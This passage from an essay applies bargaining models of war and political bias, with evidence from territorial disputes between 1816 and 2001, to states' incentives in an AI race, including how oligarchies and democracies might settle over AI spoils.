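Suppose a government run by a small elite makes the offer. Its opponent is equally likely to be strong, with a 60 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 percent chance. Add $100 million of oil income to the dispute. If the opponent is also an oligarchy, with an elite no larger than the first, the generous offer has to include an extra $60 million, which leaves the first elite with $40 million. With the lower offer, the first elite keeps $70 million if the opponent is weak and an average of $40 million if the opponent is strong and fights. That averages $55 million, so the oil makes the lower,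 riskier offer more attractive.

If the opponent is a democracy, the elite can satisfy the opponent's voters with public goods and keep all $100 million. With the risky offer, it keeps only $70 million on average, because it might lose the oil in a war against a strong opponent. This difference makes the safe offer more attractive. Private goods also make conflict less likely when a democracy makes the offer, because it can give the foreign elite oil income that its own voters don't value and keep more of the public goods. Private goods make no difference between two democracies.

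In this model, private spoils lead to conflict mainly when both governments want them. A democracy that wanted to keep the public benefits of AI could let a foreign ruler have the private ones, which is the reason for sending part of a guaranteed share to his treasury. But his citizens then get less from international agreements than they would under a democratic government.

Adding members to an oligarchy's elite can make war more likely when that elite is smaller than its opponent's. The private goods must be divided among more people, so the elite demands more of them. Higher taxes on the elite's private goods have a similar effect up to a point.

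Krainin and Ramsay use the same model to explain where political bias comes from. If a country heavily taxes its elite's gains from a settlement but lets the elite keep the spoils of war, the elite has a reason to fight. The risk of conflict is lowest when elites can keep private gains from a settlement but not from a war. For AI, this suggests that putting the revenue from dominance into an audited public fund would reduce bias more reliably than increasing every citizen's dividend. But in the country where this matters most, the ruler would have to enforce the law against himself.

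### Evidence from territorial disputes

Krainin and Ramsay tested their model on territorial claims between 1816 and 2001. For each year of each claim, the data record whether the land had valuable natural resources and whether anyone died in fighting over it. People died in about 2 percent of these years. For the first test, they left out the world wars and the Cold War and looked at 5,832 yearly observations in which the country making the claim was not a democracy.

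When the country holding the land was not a democracy either, deadly clashes occurred in 0.8 percent of years if the land had no resources and in 2.3 percent if it did. When the country holding the land was a democracy, the figure was about 0.1 percent with or without resources. The lack of an increase fits the theory, but the theory predicts a decrease. These figures don't show one, though the rate was so close to zero that it had little room to fall. The difference between the two groups is also no longer statistically significant in the strictest version of the test.

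A second test compared autocracies after 1946. It distinguished personalist regimes, in which one person controls the government, from what Krainin and Ramsay call machines, such as single-party states and military juntas, in which a wider elite shares power. When a machine claimed land held by a personalist ruler, deadly clashes occurred in 16 percent of years if the land had resources and 3.6 percent if it did not. When a personalist ruler claimed land held by a machine, clashes were less frequent if the land had resources, occurring in 0.8 percent of years compared with 5.9 percent if it did not.

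If the simple argument about small coalitions were right, personalist rulers should have been the ones fighting for oil. In the model, they have less need to fight because the larger elite on the other side must divide private goods among more people and will accept public goods instead. The evidence is thin, however. The two groups' 136 and 245 yearly observations come from only 13 and 26 separate claims, and the results do not hold when Krainin and Ramsay account for other differences between the countries making the claims.

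Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2006) argue in *Selection institutions and war aims* that leaders with small coalitions are more likely to fight for territory, because it increases the state's resources. Leaders with large coalitions more often want to change the enemy's policy. A defeated government may promise that change and go back on it after the war, so these leaders are more willing to keep fighting until they have removed the enemy's leader. Morrow and colleagues report "some support" for this argument in data on interstate disputes.

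This is the closest historical parallel to the claim that small-coalition rulers want AI dominance for its revenue. It also suggests a risk from democracies, which might try to replace a rival's government if they doubt it will keep an AI agreement. But neither study shows that a small-coalition ruler turned down a generous and reliable payment to fight.

### From war to AI competition

The definition of political bias applies to any contest in which a leader's share of the gains differs from his share of the risks. But the cost of an AI race may be very different from that of a war. War always destroys wealth, while an AI race also produces chips, power stations and useful software. If racing cost each country 2 percent of its wealth instead of 10, the leader in the earlier example would race if his bias were above 1.2, rather than above 2. If the race also carried a one in ten risk of destroying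 everything, that threshold would rise to about 2.3. So the danger of catastrophe could deter a moderately biased ruler if he believed in it.

The spoils of AI dominance are also less certain than those of conquest. A conquered oil field can earn revenue for decades, but a lead in AI models has so far lasted months, and outsiders can copy much of what the leader produces. The territorial evidence therefore applies better to data centers, energy and chip factories than to models. If a lead would soon disappear, a ruler has more reason to accept a permanent share. He might still want the lead if he believed a few months were enough to make it permanent.

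Jackson and Morelli also assume that both sides know the odds. Nobody knows the odds of winning an AI race, and governments and companies hide what their best systems can do. Krainin and Ramsay's model is more realistic in this respect, since one side is unsure of the other's strength. In that model, war can break out even between unbiased leaders, because a country may make an offer that its opponent is strong enough to refuse.

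Cheating on this bargain is also harder to see than an invasion, because a government could accept a guaranteed share and continue a secret AI program in ordinary data centers. Jackson and Morelli's results for leaders who can't commit themselves are therefore the more relevant ones unless inspectors can detect cheating.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are a mixed pair in Krainin and Ramsay's terms. Taken literally, their model implies that larger private gains from AI would make peace between them more likely, because a settlement could leave those gains with China's elite while American voters received public benefits. That implication holds only if American negotiators ignore private goods. A president whose relatives or donors owned large stakes in AI companies would want some of the private gains for their own side, so the two countries would bargain more like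 a pair of oligarchies.
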